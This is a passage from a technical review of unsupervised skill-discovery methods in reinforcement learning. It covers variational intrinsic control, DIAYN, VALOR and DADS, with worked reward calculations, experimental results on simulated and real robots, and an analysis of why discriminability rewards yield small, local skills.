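With equal choice, option 1 earns more than the average, so an agent that learns its prior will choose it more often. The pressure stops when the agent reaches each final state half the time. The mutual information is then ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and it makes no difference how the agent divides the other half between options 2 and 3. (In practice learned priors were to prove troublesome, because they tend to collapse onto a few options.)

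*Entropic Desired Dynamics for Intrinsic Control* (Hansen, Desjardins and colleagues) later turned this objective into an informal definition of mastery, which an agent has "when it has maximised the effective number of states it can reliably reach". Mastery in this sense depends on how many states the agent can reliably reach, regardless of whether it found them difficult to reach or is still improving.

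### Training explicit options

Gregor and colleagues gave two algorithms. In the first, the options are explicit, meaning that each has its own label. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, set out its steps:

1. In state s₀, the agent draws a label z from the prior.
2. It follows the policy for that label until the option ends in s_f.
3. The discriminator adjusts its parameters to give z a higher probability for this pair of states.
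4. The program calculates the reward, ln q(z | s₀, s_f) − ln p(z | s₀).
5. A standard reinforcement-learning method adjusts the policy to increase the reward.
6. The prior shifts towards z if the reward was high and away from it if the reward was low.
7. The agent begins again with s_f as its new starting state.

In step 6, "high" means higher than the average reward from that starting state, which the program tracks. This running average is also an estimate of what *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls effective empowerment, the information that the agent's present set of options achieves. Potential empowerment, the most that any set could achieve from the same state, may be much higher.

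The first test was a grid where a random push moved the agent after one step in five. Gregor and colleagues gave the agent 30 options with a uniform prior. Each option had a 5% chance of ending at each step, so it lasted about 20 steps on average. A confident, correct inference of the option gave a reward of about ln 30 = 3.40 nats. The agent could get this reward regularly only if the options ended in different places, and after training each option headed for its own small part of the grid.

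The discriminator in this method can use both the starting state and the final state, but it doesn't have to use the start. In *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) trained 16 options from pixels on a simulated arm with two joints. Each option moved the arm into one posture regardless of where it began, and the arm rarely opened out. The objective permits this because once the final image identifies the option, the starting image adds no information. Baumli and colleagues therefore trained a second discriminator that saw only the final state, and subtracted the probability it gave the true option from the probability the original discriminator gave it. The resulting options turned the joints by a certain amount from wherever they started, which is closer to a skill that could be reused in a new place.

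### Committing in advance or reacting

An action sequence fixed beforehand is *open-loop*, and a policy that takes account of each new observation is *closed-loop*. Capdepuy had already shown by example in 2010 that feedback increases empowerment, as Salge and colleagues report, but most researchers had stayed with the open-loop version because the mathematics was simpler.

When an agent reacts to what it observes, information flows both ways between its actions and its observations. Capdepuy handled this with *directed information*, which counts only the influence of actions on later observations, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) still treats this as the right starting point. Gregor and colleagues could use ordinary mutual information because the agent draws its label before anything happens, so any relationship between the label and the final state must come from the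 label's influence on the world.

They built a "dangerous" grid in which a narrow corridor opens into a square with cells coloured like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe moves on one colour, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to the far end of the corridor, where it stays stuck for a long time. Even a safe move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was.

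Suppose, for illustration, that safe moves fail one time in ten. An agent that has fixed its actions in advance will not notice a failure, and its next action will be the wrong kind for the cell it is still standing on. A six-step plan avoids this only if the first five moves all succeed, which happens 59% of the time, and a 20-step plan avoids it only 14% of the time. An agent that looks at its cell before every move can always avoid this mistake.

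Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment of every cell for sequences of one to six actions. It was low throughout the square and fell as the sequences became longer, so an agent guided by it would prefer the corridor. They then trained closed-loop options, which learned to travel safely to different parts of the square. The number of cells these options can reach grows roughly quadratically with their length, and they conclude that an agent with such options would prefer the middle of the square. They demonstrated the options but not an agent that moved around to find the best starting place.

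*Variational Intrinsic Control* argues that ordinary life is much like this contrived-looking grid. People walk around cities safely, but someone who settled every step before leaving home would probably be run over. Mohamed and Rezende had already let their agent react when it acted. *Variational Intrinsic Control* goes further and concludes that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment". An agent that underestimates what it can do in a place will avoid it, even if it would have coped well there.

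### Noisy rewards and unfamiliar places

Explicit options worked in these small grids with a limited number of labels and a simple linear function, but failed when Gregor and colleagues replaced that function with neural networks. The method worked again when they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. But when they replaced the numbered labels with continuous ones, only some runs succeeded.

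They suggest that the reward was too noisy and changed too much. The policy learns from the discriminator's outputs while the discriminator is still learning what the policy does. Božić and colleagues point out that the reward reflects the real objective only once both the discriminator and the learned prior have converged, and neither has converged during training.

The reward could also discourage exploration. For an agent with 30 equally likely options, the reward is close to ln 30 ≈ 3.40 in a familiar place, where the discriminator identifies the option correctly. In a place the agent has never seen, the reward is ln(1/30) + ln 30 = 0 if the discriminator assigns equal probability to every option. If it assigns high probability to a wrong option and only 0.001 to the right one, the reward is −3.51. The agent therefore learns not to return, even though the new place might have given it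 another distinguishable option.

Božić and colleagues are less concerned about the zero. Empowerment counts only influence the agent can perceive, so on their reading it should be neutral about a state the agent cannot yet connect with anything it did. That may be a fair reading of empowerment, but it makes the reward a poor match for effectance. In White's account and in RIDE, new effects keep an agent interested, whereas here they reduce its reward until the discriminator learns to link them to what the agent did.

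### Using the actions themselves as options

The second algorithm drops the labels. One policy, π^p, chooses the agent's actions. Another, π^q, is given the final observation x_f as well, and tries to infer each action that π^p took on the way there. The options are implicit in these choices. The reward for a whole episode is

r = Σ [ln π^q(a_t | h_t, x_f) − ln π^p(a_t | h_t)],

where h_t is what the agent has seen and done up to step t, and the sum runs over all the steps.

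If five actions are equally likely at some step and the final observation reveals which one the agent took, that step adds ln 5 = 1.61 nats. If the action did not affect where the agent ended up, the final observation does not improve π^q's prediction of the action, and the step adds nothing. The total therefore measures how many of the agent's choices had distinguishable consequences.

This arrangement makes the inference much easier to learn because an action such as "left" has a fixed meaning from the start, while an arbitrary label such as 17 means nothing until the agent has learned to do something distinctive under it. Even random wandering produces useful training examples, since every episode pairs some actions with the place they led to. Gregor and colleagues therefore added an exploratory update. In some episodes the agent takes extra random actions, and the program uses these episodes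 to train π^q without updating π^p. When π^p later reaches the same places, π^q can already partly infer which actions led there.

Implicit options also remove the limit that the number of labels places on the reward. For an episode of 15 steps with five possible actions per step, the ceiling is 15 ln 5, or about 24 nats, so in practice the limit is the number of outcomes the agent can learn to control.

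Gregor and colleagues first tried implicit options on a 25 × 25 grid divided into four rooms with narrow doors. An agent moving at random rarely leaves the room it starts in. After training, the agent went straight through the doors, and the end points of its 25-step episodes were spread almost evenly across the cells it could reach. Its average empowerment was 6.0 nats, equivalent to 403 states. In a three-dimensional simulated world that the agent saw only as 40 × 40 colour images, it reached 5.4 nats in 12 steps, equivalent to 221 states.

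In another experiment the agent could push blocks around a six-by-six grid. Without blocks it could end up in at most 36 places, or 3.6 nats. With three blocks and 15 steps, the average empowerment reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 states. The agent learned to move around first, and its empowerment rose again later as it learned to control the blocks. Nobody had marked the blocks as interesting, whereas the playroom's designers had picked its salient events by hand. An onlooker would reasonably say that the agent had become more competent. Its reward rose because it could do more, and would have stayed just as high if it had then stopped learning.

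Gregor and colleagues also tested whether practice helped agents collect an external reward later. In a four-room grid of 15 by 15 cells, agents practised for different lengths of time before an external reward appeared at one location. The program then added 30 times the external reward to the intrinsic one. Agents that had practised collected the reward significantly faster than an agent trained on the external reward alone. The researchers call this a proof of principle, which seems right because they tested only one reward in one small grid.

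### Control without understanding

*Variational Intrinsic Control* argues that an agent with no task should seek control over its environment. Schmidhuber's learning progress instead rewards an agent for getting better at predicting its observations. Gregor and colleagues think this is the wrong goal, because "agents can often control an environment perfectly well without much understanding". Standard reinforcement-learning programs, for example, can learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what will happen next. Gregor and colleagues add that trying to understand the environment might distract an agent and reduce its control.

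In one experiment, two dots moved at random around the four-room grid. The agent could see the dots but they had no effect on it, and it reached the same empowerment as it did without them.

The second used pairs of handwritten digits. One action left both digits alone, and the other four raised or lowered one of them by 1, with 9 and 0 next to each other. After each action the program showed a random example of each digit from a collection of 60,000 images. This allowed 3.6 billion possible pictures, but the agent could control only which of 100 pairs of digits appeared. In ten steps it could get from any pair to any other. It reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 of the 100 states, although nobody had told it which images showed the same digit.

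This is good evidence that an agent can disregard what it cannot influence, but weaker evidence that understanding is a distraction, since the dots and the handwriting had no bearing on anything the agent could do. Gregor and colleagues mention falling leaves and traffic as things beyond an agent's control, but a pedestrian who can ignore the leaves still has to pay close attention to the cars. The digit agent also learned to tell a 3 from an 8, which most people would call knowledge, but it did so only because the difference mattered for control.

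The method also involves prediction, since the reward depends on how well the discriminator infers the agent's choices, but it does not require predicting the world. In Mirolli and Baldassarre's terms, its function is control and its mechanism is prediction of the agent's own choices.

In discussing empowerment, Gregor and colleagues also stress, as earlier work had not, that a possible outcome is of no use to an agent that cannot learn to achieve it. They therefore argue that an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than those where it has the most control now. This is closer to a motive for becoming competent than anything in their reward. They leave the search for better starting states to later work, and both of their algorithms teach the agent what it can do from the states it happens to start in.

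### How noise affects the measurements

Gregor and colleagues also compared open-loop and closed-loop options on larger grids, again with random pushes after each step. They used the implicit algorithm for both kinds and made an agent open-loop by giving its network only the first and last states. The figures give the equivalent number of states that each agent could reliably reach.

| Grid | Cells per side | Steps per option | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
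|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest grid, the closed-loop agent could reach almost ten times as many states as the open-loop agent, 45.9 against 4.7. Doubling the number of steps hardly helped the open-loop agents, because by then they had lost track of where they were. Noise greatly reduced the number of states that even the closed-loop agent could reach, since without the pushes it had reached 403 in a grid of the same size.

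Four years later, *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that the reward for implicit options is biased in stochastic worlds, where the same action can have different results, and that this bias leads agents to worse solutions. The reward adds up only the agent's own choices. But the route to a final state also includes moves that the environment made, such as a random push through a door, and these too are informative about where the agent will end up. The correction adds a matching term for every such move:

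ln p(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, s_f) − ln p(s_{t+1} | h_t, a_t).

This term is zero when each action has only one possible result, so in worlds without noise the original reward was already right.

Once chance moves count as part of the option, the option describes a complete route, including the end point, so knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the final state. The correction therefore changes the total, which on average becomes H(S_f | s₀), the variety of the final states.

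Suppose one corridor leads to a hall with three exits, and another leads to a revolving door that puts the agent at random into one of two rooms, each with two exits. The original reward gives ln 3 = 1.10 nats for the hall and ln 2 = 0.69 for the revolving door, because the agent chooses between only two exits behind that door. The corrected reward still gives 1.10 for the hall but ln 4 = 1.39 for the revolving door, so the agent now prefers it. If empowerment means what an agent can bring about by choosing an option beforehand, the revolving door provides 0.69 nats, and the original reward is the better measure of control in this example. In the digit world, if the final state is the picture itself, the corrected total would approach 22 nats instead of 4.6, and nearly all of it would come from handwriting the agent did not choose.

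## Skills rewarded for being distinguishable, 2018 to 2019

Gregor and colleagues had trouble with labelled options as soon as they used neural networks. Two years later, in *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) got a similar reward to work on simulated bodies with several joints, which learned to run, hop and flip without being given a task. VALOR (2018) and DADS (2019) also reward an agent when its skills have distinguishable results. The three methods differ mainly in what they treat as a result, which strongly affects the skills an agent learns.

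### The objective and the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues started from three ideas. First, a skill should determine which states the agent visits, so that different skills lead to different states. Second, an observer should recognise the skill from those states and not from the actions, because an action that changes nothing is invisible from outside. For example, someone watching a robot arm hold a cup can't tell how hard it is gripping if the cup doesn't move. Third, the agent should act as randomly as it can while the skill remains recognisable. An agent that acts randomly may wander into states that another skill often leads to, and the observer will then confuse the two, so skills that are both random and recognisable have to keep well apart.

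The objective has one term for each idea:

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S).

The first term is the information that a visited state gives about the skill. The second is the randomness of the actions, taking all the skills together. The third subtracts whatever the actions would reveal about the skill to someone who already knew the state. Writing out the two information terms makes H(A | S) cancel, which leaves

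H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z).

H(Z) is constant because the agent draws skill labels with equal probability. H(Z | S) is small when the skill is easy to infer from the state, and H(A | S, Z) is large when the actions within each skill are random.

At the start of an episode the program draws a label z, and the policy keeps it until the episode ends, at most 1,000 steps later. At every step, the discriminator sees the current state and assigns a probability to each label. The agent earns

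r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z),

which comes from the same lower bound as the reward in variational intrinsic control. The program then adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward and the discriminator to guess better. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds the incentive for random action itself, and Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1.

With four skills, p(z) is 1/4. The reward is 0 when the discriminator gives the true skill a probability of 25%, the chance level. It rises to ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 at 50% and falls to −0.92 at 10%. It cannot exceed ln 4 = 1.39.

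In the lamp example, the designer could drop the constant ln p(z) without changing which behaviour was best, but this no longer holds if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Without the constant, every reward is zero or negative, so the agent does best to end the episode as soon as possible. Including it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, so the agent gains by keeping the episode going. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the constant for this reason, and suggest removing it for tasks that an agent should finish quickly.

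### Why the learned prior collapsed

Eysenbach and colleagues credit their success on harder problems to three changes from variational intrinsic control. The discriminator uses every state instead of only the last one, so the agent gets feedback throughout the episode. The skills act as randomly as possible. The prior stays uniform, whereas Gregor and colleagues' algorithm shifts it towards options that earn high rewards. This last change is smaller than it sounds, because Gregor and colleagues had kept the prior fixed in their experiments with explicit options, as Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*.

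Eysenbach and colleagues tested the effect of a learned prior by adding one to DIAYN and training 50 skills on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. They measured the effective number of skills, e^H(Z), which is 50 when the agent uses all the skills equally often. This number quickly fell about tenfold, so the agent was using only a handful of skills. The same thing happened when they trained an agent to balance a pole and another to drive a car up a hill.

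"Diversity Is All You Need" (2018) attributes the collapse of a learned prior onto a few skills to the "Matthew Effect", Robert Merton's name for the way recognition in science goes to those who already have it. The learned prior makes p(z) proportional to e^ℓ(z), where ℓ(z) is the average of ln q for skill z and q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct skill. Suppose there are two skills, and q is consistently 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The agent will then choose the first 64% of the time and the second 36%. The first skill gets almost twice as much practice, which makes it even easier to recognise and widens the gap.

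In the earlier example, where two of the three options led to the same state, the agent lost nothing by shifting the prior because one option was redundant. During training, however, a skill may be hard to recognise only because the agent has hardly practised it. A learned prior increases effective empowerment but may prevent the agent from developing such skills. A fixed prior makes the agent keep practising the skills it is bad at.

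### The best solution on a grid

Eysenbach and colleagues also analysed the objective on an N by N grid. Suppose one skill wanders evenly over the top half and a second over the bottom half. The skill can then be identified from any cell, so H(Z | S) is 0 and the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the maximum for two equally likely skills. Without the reward for randomness, an even division of the states is therefore optimal.

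Including it creates a small conflict along the border, where a skill has to avoid moves that would take it into the other half. The even division therefore falls short of the optimum by at most ln 4/(2N), or 0.07 nats on a ten-by-ten grid. The loss grows with the length of the border, so the objective favours dividing a rectangular room across its shorter side and a building at its doorways.

The paper describes the even division as the unique optimum, but the proof does not show that it is unique, and dividing the grid into left and right halves scores exactly the same. The information term is at its maximum whenever the two skills never share a cell, so it would still be 0.69 nats if one skill stayed in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right. Only the reward for randomness makes the halves better, because an agent staying in a corner can choose freely between only two moves.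 On the ten-by-ten grid, this gives the halves an advantage of 0.62 nats, which shrinks to 0.06 when the reward for randomness is given a weight of 0.1, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments.

An agent can also reach the optimum without learning much about its world. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a five-state example in which only one of the possible first actions reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. In every optimal set of DIAYN skills, the agent takes that action at most half the time. This constructed case concerns the exact objective rather than a trained agent, but it shows that the objective doesn't reward an agent for discovering such facts.

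### What the agents learned

Eysenbach and colleagues trained three simulated bodies. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, but some of its skills consisted of falling over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

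"Diversity Is All You Need" scored each hopper, half-cheetah and ant skill on the standard benchmark for that body, which rewards moving forwards. The agents had never received this reward. Hopper skills that hopped or stood for a whole episode scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained on the task itself reach 1,000 to 3,000. Some half-cheetah skills also scored well. No ant skill scored above 1,000, which is roughly what an untrained ant gets for doing nothing, because the benchmark includes a bonus for survival. In two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, the agents found several solutions. Some drivers backed up first to gain speed, while others went forwards, then back, then forwards again.

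These results are striking for an agent trained without the task rewards, but they need two qualifications. First, someone still has to use the benchmark's reward to find the good skill among the 50. Second, the hopper's episodes end when it falls, which gives the agent a strong incentive to balance even though balancing is not explicitly rewarded. With 50 skills, the agent can earn up to ln 50 = 3.91 per step, so (ignoring discounting) a perfectly recognisable skill that falls after 100 steps earns 391, compared with 3,912 for one that lasts all 1,000.

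Božić and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original settings, and their results were consistent with this rule mattering. They reproduced the results for the hopper, the pole and the car. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes continue after a fall, none of the 50 skills produced running. The agent held a different static pose for each skill, sometimes lying on its back, and the discriminator could easily tell the poses apart. They found nothing wrong with the optimisation, because holding distinguishable poses is an effective way to maximise the reward.

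It is not clear why their half-cheetah behaved so differently from the original. Eysenbach and colleagues had found that the choice of random seed made little difference. Achiam and colleagues, who wrote their own version of DIAYN, did get skills that travelled, but these moved less than the published ones. They suspected that the cause was their learning algorithm, which encouraged random action in a different way. The running and flipping may therefore depend a good deal on soft actor-critic as well as on the reward for being distinguishable.

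### Putting the skills to use

The most direct use of a skill is as a starting point for learning a task. Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each benchmark and continued training it on the benchmark's own reward. With all three bodies, these agents learned the task faster than agents starting from scratch. The comparison leaves out the time spent discovering the skills, which is fair only if gathering experience without a task takes negligible resources or if that time is spread over many later tasks.

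They also trained a second policy to choose among the finished skills, holding each choice for 10 steps on the half-cheetah and 100 on the ant. The half-cheetah had to jump hurdles. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order and earned a reward only on reaching each one. On both tasks this beat the other methods they tried, including VIME, which trains a single policy with a bonus for exploring. The ant did better still when the discriminator was given only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that the skills had to take it to different places. By restricting the discriminator in this way, they decided which differences counted as interesting, much as the designers of the playroom had.

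An agent may not change its behavior when a controller switches its skill. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues used DIAYN for part of a four-legged robot's training. They found that an agent trained with one label per episode tended to "lock in" and carry on as before if the label changed later. They suspect that such an agent infers its skill from its current state and stays in a configuration that has been earning reward. Drawing new labels during the episode fixed the problem.

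Learned rewards of this kind can also replace hand-written ones in much larger systems. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that an agent for tasks based on the computer game NetHack learned more slowly with rewards from a DIAYN discriminator than with hand-written rewards. But it ended up performing about as well, and clearly better than an agent without options.

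DIAYN can also imitate an expert. Given the states that the expert passed through, the program multiplies the probabilities that the discriminator gives a skill for each state, and picks the skill with the highest product. The half-cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. Across 600 further imitation tasks, agents with 50 skills came closer to the expert than agents with 5. The experts in those tasks were skills from another run of DIAYN, so their behaviour was of the kind that the method already produces.

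An agent that imitates this way can only choose the closest of its existing skills. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) instead learns a representation from recorded motions, freezes it, and then uses one reward for both imitation and discovery. The reward is highest when the agent passes through exactly the recorded states, so the agent can learn a new motion.

### VALOR and whole trajectories

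Achiam and colleagues compared skill discovery to an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one encodes a message and the other recovers it. The label is the message, the agent encodes it by moving, and the discriminator, which they call a decoder, is trained to recover it. Variational intrinsic control and DIAYN both fit this description, with decoders that infer the label from states. The decoder in VALOR (Variational Autoencoding Learning of Options by Reinforcement) uses the whole trajectory.

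Achiam and colleagues wanted agents to learn ways of moving, such as moving in a circle, instead of places to reach. Their decoder therefore takes 11 observations spaced evenly over the episode and uses only the changes between them. It can distinguish skills that pass through the same states in a different order, but not two poses that an agent is holding, since neither involves any change. The decoder is not given the agent's actions, because the agent could then use them to signal its label and ignore the world.

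Achiam and colleagues trained VALOR, variational intrinsic control and DIAYN with 64 skills each on several simulated bodies. All three learned to move at various speeds and in various directions, and they did about equally well by the available measures. DIAYN learned fastest because it got feedback at every step, but it was also more likely to learn to reach a fixed state and stay there. Achiam and colleagues caution that judging such behaviours is partly subjective and that their results are not definitive.

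Achiam and colleagues also increased the number of skills during training. The agent starts with a few labels, and whenever the decoder gives the right one an average probability of about 0.86, the program raises the number of labels from K to 1.5K + 1, rounded down. An agent that has mastered 40 skills therefore gets 61 labels, and its maximum reward rises from ln 40 = 3.69 to ln 61 = 4.11. This made training faster and steadier in most cases. It also partly answers the objection that an agent with two reliable skills has no reason to take an interest in a third lamp, because here success leads to a harder problem. But the program adds the labels, and the agent gets no reward for triggering the increase. A simple simulated agent learned hundreds of skills this way, though they warn that it may only have been dividing the same behaviour more finely.

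A simulated hand learned to point, to bring thumb and forefinger together and to make "one common rude gesture", as well as postures that would be painful for a person. A simulated toddler, with 335 numbers describing its state, had learned only 40 skills after 15,000 rounds of training. All of them were very unnatural, and it neither crawled nor walked. Achiam and colleagues think this is a basic limitation, because the movements that people consider natural are a vanishingly small fraction of all the distinguishable ways such a body can move, and nothing in the objective favours them.

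They also tested whether an ant could use its VALOR skills to get through a maze. It learned about as well as an ant without any skills. This is less encouraging than DIAYN's results on hurdles and waypoints, but the tasks differed, so the two papers don't settle how often such skills give an agent a real advantage.

### DADS and predictable consequences

A skill can be distinguishable and still be hard to use. If an agent's "walk left" skill takes it two metres one time and six the next, a discriminator may have no difficulty recognising it, but a planner will not know where the agent will end up. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, therefore asked how an agent could discover skills with predictable consequences. DADS maximises

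I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z),

where S is the current state and S′ the next one. The first term is high when different skills lead to different next states, and the second is low when the agent can predict the next state from the current state and the skill.

Instead of a discriminator that guesses the skill, DADS learns a model q(s′ | s, z) of what each skill does next. The reward compares the model's prediction for the skill in use with its average prediction over L skills drawn from the prior:

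r = ln [ q(s′ | s, z) / ( (1/L) Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ) ) ].

Suppose an agent has four skills, each of which usually moves it in a different direction. When the agent uses the north skill and goes north, the model gives this move a probability of 0.7 under that skill and 0.1 under each of the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03. If the agent goes east instead, the move has a probability of 0.1 under the north skill and the same average of 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. A move that is equally likely under all four skills earns zero reward, however predictable it is.

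In variational intrinsic control, a poor discriminator could only underestimate the agent's control. But DADS also has to approximate the average in the denominator, and an error there can raise the estimate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true lower bound, but found that it worked well enough in practice.

DADS's skills differed from DIAYN's as expected. Sharma and colleagues found that the half-cheetah ran forwards and backwards but did not learn to flip, because it is hard to predict how a flip will land. The ant seldom turned over. A simulated humanoid learned to walk stably in various directions, although its body was much simpler than that of the toddler on which VALOR had failed. DADS also allowed continuous labels. When the ant's label consisted of two numbers, its walking direction shifted gradually as they changed.

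Sharma and colleagues compared ants trained with DADS and DIAYN, judging the skills in both cases only by the ant's horizontal position. An ant's path varied much less when it repeated a DADS skill than when it repeated a DIAYN skill. A second policy learned to steer an ant to a goal by choosing among DADS skills, but could not do so with DIAYN skills.

The model of what each skill does can also replace this second policy. Given a goal, the agent generates several sequences of skills, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and picks the best. It runs the first skill in that sequence for a set number of steps, then plans again from where it ends up. When rewards were rare, it planned four skills ahead and held each for 25 steps, so each plan covered 100 steps with only four decisions.

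The ant could reach new goals in this way without further training. It did better than planners that predicted the effects of individual actions, including one that had trained on the very goal used in the test. Sharma and colleagues also compared it with an agent trained directly to reach goals up to 10 metres away along each axis. The DADS ant's performance declined gradually as goals got further away, while the other agent's fell suddenly beyond the range it had practised. (It helped that the skills were built around horizontal position, which was what the test measured.)

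DADS complicates the argument in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that an agent can control its environment without understanding it, because DADS agents learn to predict the effects of their skills as part of learning to control. Those predictions let the ant plan for a goal it had never trained on. The agents still get no reward for understanding anything their skills don't affect.

### Twenty hours on a real robot

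DADS needed about 16 million steps of experience to train a simulated ant, far too many for a physical robot. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) cut this by up to a factor of four by letting the agent learn from older experience as well as new. They then trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, in a walled area four metres square. They started with two robots but later used one to avoid collisions. Cameras tracked the robot's position, and the program scored its skills only by where they took it.

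Training took 20 hours, spread over three days, and about 300,000 steps. An episode ended early if the robot tilted too far, and in the first hour it mostly learned to stay upright. For the next few hours it moved almost at random and received little reward. After five or six hours it had a regular gait but could not control its direction. A few hours later it could walk in particular directions and the reward rose quickly, and by the sixteenth hour it was adding new directions. This order was not programmed. It follows from the reward, because a robot that keeps falling over cannot make its movements predictable. An observer could easily describe the same progress as a young animal learning to walk.

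In 20 trials with randomly chosen skills, the robot covered an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell once. It could also use its learned model to plan a walk to a goal without further training. Sharma and colleagues openly reported that people had to set the robot back on its feet, carry it away from the walls, tighten its screws and sometimes replace its motors. They stopped training while the reward was still rising because they had run out of room. In 2025, Cathomen and colleagues judged the skills relatively simple and noted some undesirable movements. They trained their own robot in simulation, with added rewards for safe and steady behaviour, before moving its skills to the real machine.

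### What each method counts as an outcome

Klissarov and colleagues distinguish these methods by what they use to recognise a skill. Variational intrinsic control uses the final state, DIAYN uses every visited state, and DADS uses the step from one state to the next. VALOR uses the pattern of change over a whole episode. A few simple cases show how much this choice matters. In each, two skills differ only in the way described, and the agent's state is its position or pose.

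| Difference between the skills | Variational intrinsic control | DIAYN | VALOR | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They hold two different poses without moving | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| They take different routes to the same place | Does not count | Counts along the way | Counts | Counts where the routes part |
| They go round the same circle in opposite directions and finish where they began | Does not count | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

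The first row explains much of the difference between the skills that DIAYN and DADS produced. A DIAYN agent can earn the maximum reward at every step by getting into a recognisable pose and staying there. Under the exact DADS objective, a pose that already identifies the skill earns nothing, because the next state adds no further information about the skill. The agent has to keep doing something whose result depends on the skill.

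Because mutual information is symmetric, a method can either predict the result from the skill or infer the skill from the result. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), which still uses variational intrinsic control and DIAYN as baselines, also tests a reversed DADS that infers the skill from the transitions. Researchers still have to choose which parts of the state to include. The ant learned to navigate better when the discriminator received only its position. Cathomen and colleagues used DIAYN for the orientation of their robot's body but another method for its position, because the range of orientations is limited to one full turn.

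## Why distinguishable skills can stay small, 2020 to 2022

A robot's position, unlike its orientation, has no natural limit, but a reward for being distinguishable gives the robot little reason to travel. Suppose a robot ant has four equally likely skills that take it ten centimetres north, south, east and west. Once the discriminator can identify the skill with certainty, the reward is ln 4 = 1.39 nats per trial. Skills that take the ant ten metres would get the same reward, because the reward cannot exceed the entropy of the skill label.

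Distance matters only while the discriminator is unsure. Suppose the ant's end points scatter around the intended spot with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each direction, however far it goes. For a trial that ends exactly on the spot, d centimetres from the start, an ideal discriminator gives a reward of

ln 4 − 2 ln(1 + e^(−d²/4)).

| Distance travelled | Probability given to the true skill | Reward (nats) |
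|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 cm | 32% | 0.23 |
| 2 cm | 53% | 0.76 |
| 4 cm | 96% | 1.35 |
| 6 cm | over 99.9% | 1.39 |
| 10 cm | over 99.9% | 1.39 |
| 10 m | over 99.9% | 1.39 |

Nearly all the reward comes from the first four centimetres. Beyond six centimetres, the ant gains nothing by going further, and it may lose reward if a longer walk makes it more likely to fall over or veer off. The formula has no term for difficulty or usefulness, so a somersault earns no more than a twitch that is equally easy to recognise.

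More labels raise the maximum mutual information, but the extra skills can still fit in a small area. With the same scatter, 64 end points spaced 10 cm apart fit in a square 70 cm across, and the discriminator would confuse them in only about 2% of trials.

### Familiar states pay more than new ones

The standard rewards also discourage an agent from exploring new states. As with variational intrinsic control, a familiar state gives a reward of up to ln N for N equally likely skills, while a new one may give none. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) showed that this also applies to methods like DADS, which predict the state from the skill, even if all the probability estimates match the agent's past behaviour. If no skill has ever led to a state, its estimated probability is equally small under all of them, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1 and the reward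 is zero.

Campos and colleagues tested this in two-dimensional mazes, where the agent was a point that observed its position but not the walls. Other researchers had used simulated robots, but a robot may fail to travel simply because walking is hard to learn, a problem a point does not have. They gave the agent ten skills and 50 steps per episode, and trained it with simplified versions of DIAYN and DADS.

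In a maze whose rooms were joined by narrow gaps, most skills from both methods went to different parts of the first room. An untrained network with random weights had already covered about the same area, so training had divided the agent's existing behaviour into recognisable parts without adding to it. In a long corridor, starting the agent at the left instead of in the centre completely changed the skills the methods found.

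The simplified DIAYN agent shows that the theoretical zero is only part of the explanation. Its discriminator had divided the entire maze into regions, one for each skill, including places the agent had never been. Because a network extends its guesses to unfamiliar places, some of those places would have given high rewards. But a skill earned the maximum reward as soon as it entered its own region, so the agent, like the ant, had no reason to continue.

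Campos and colleagues kept the mutual-information objective but split the work into three stages:

1. In the exploring stage, the program collects states spread as evenly as possible over the environment.
2. In the discovery stage, an autoencoder divides these states into regions and assigns a label to each.
3. In the learning stage, the agent earns ln q(s | z), where q is the autoencoder's fixed estimate of how likely state s is under label z.

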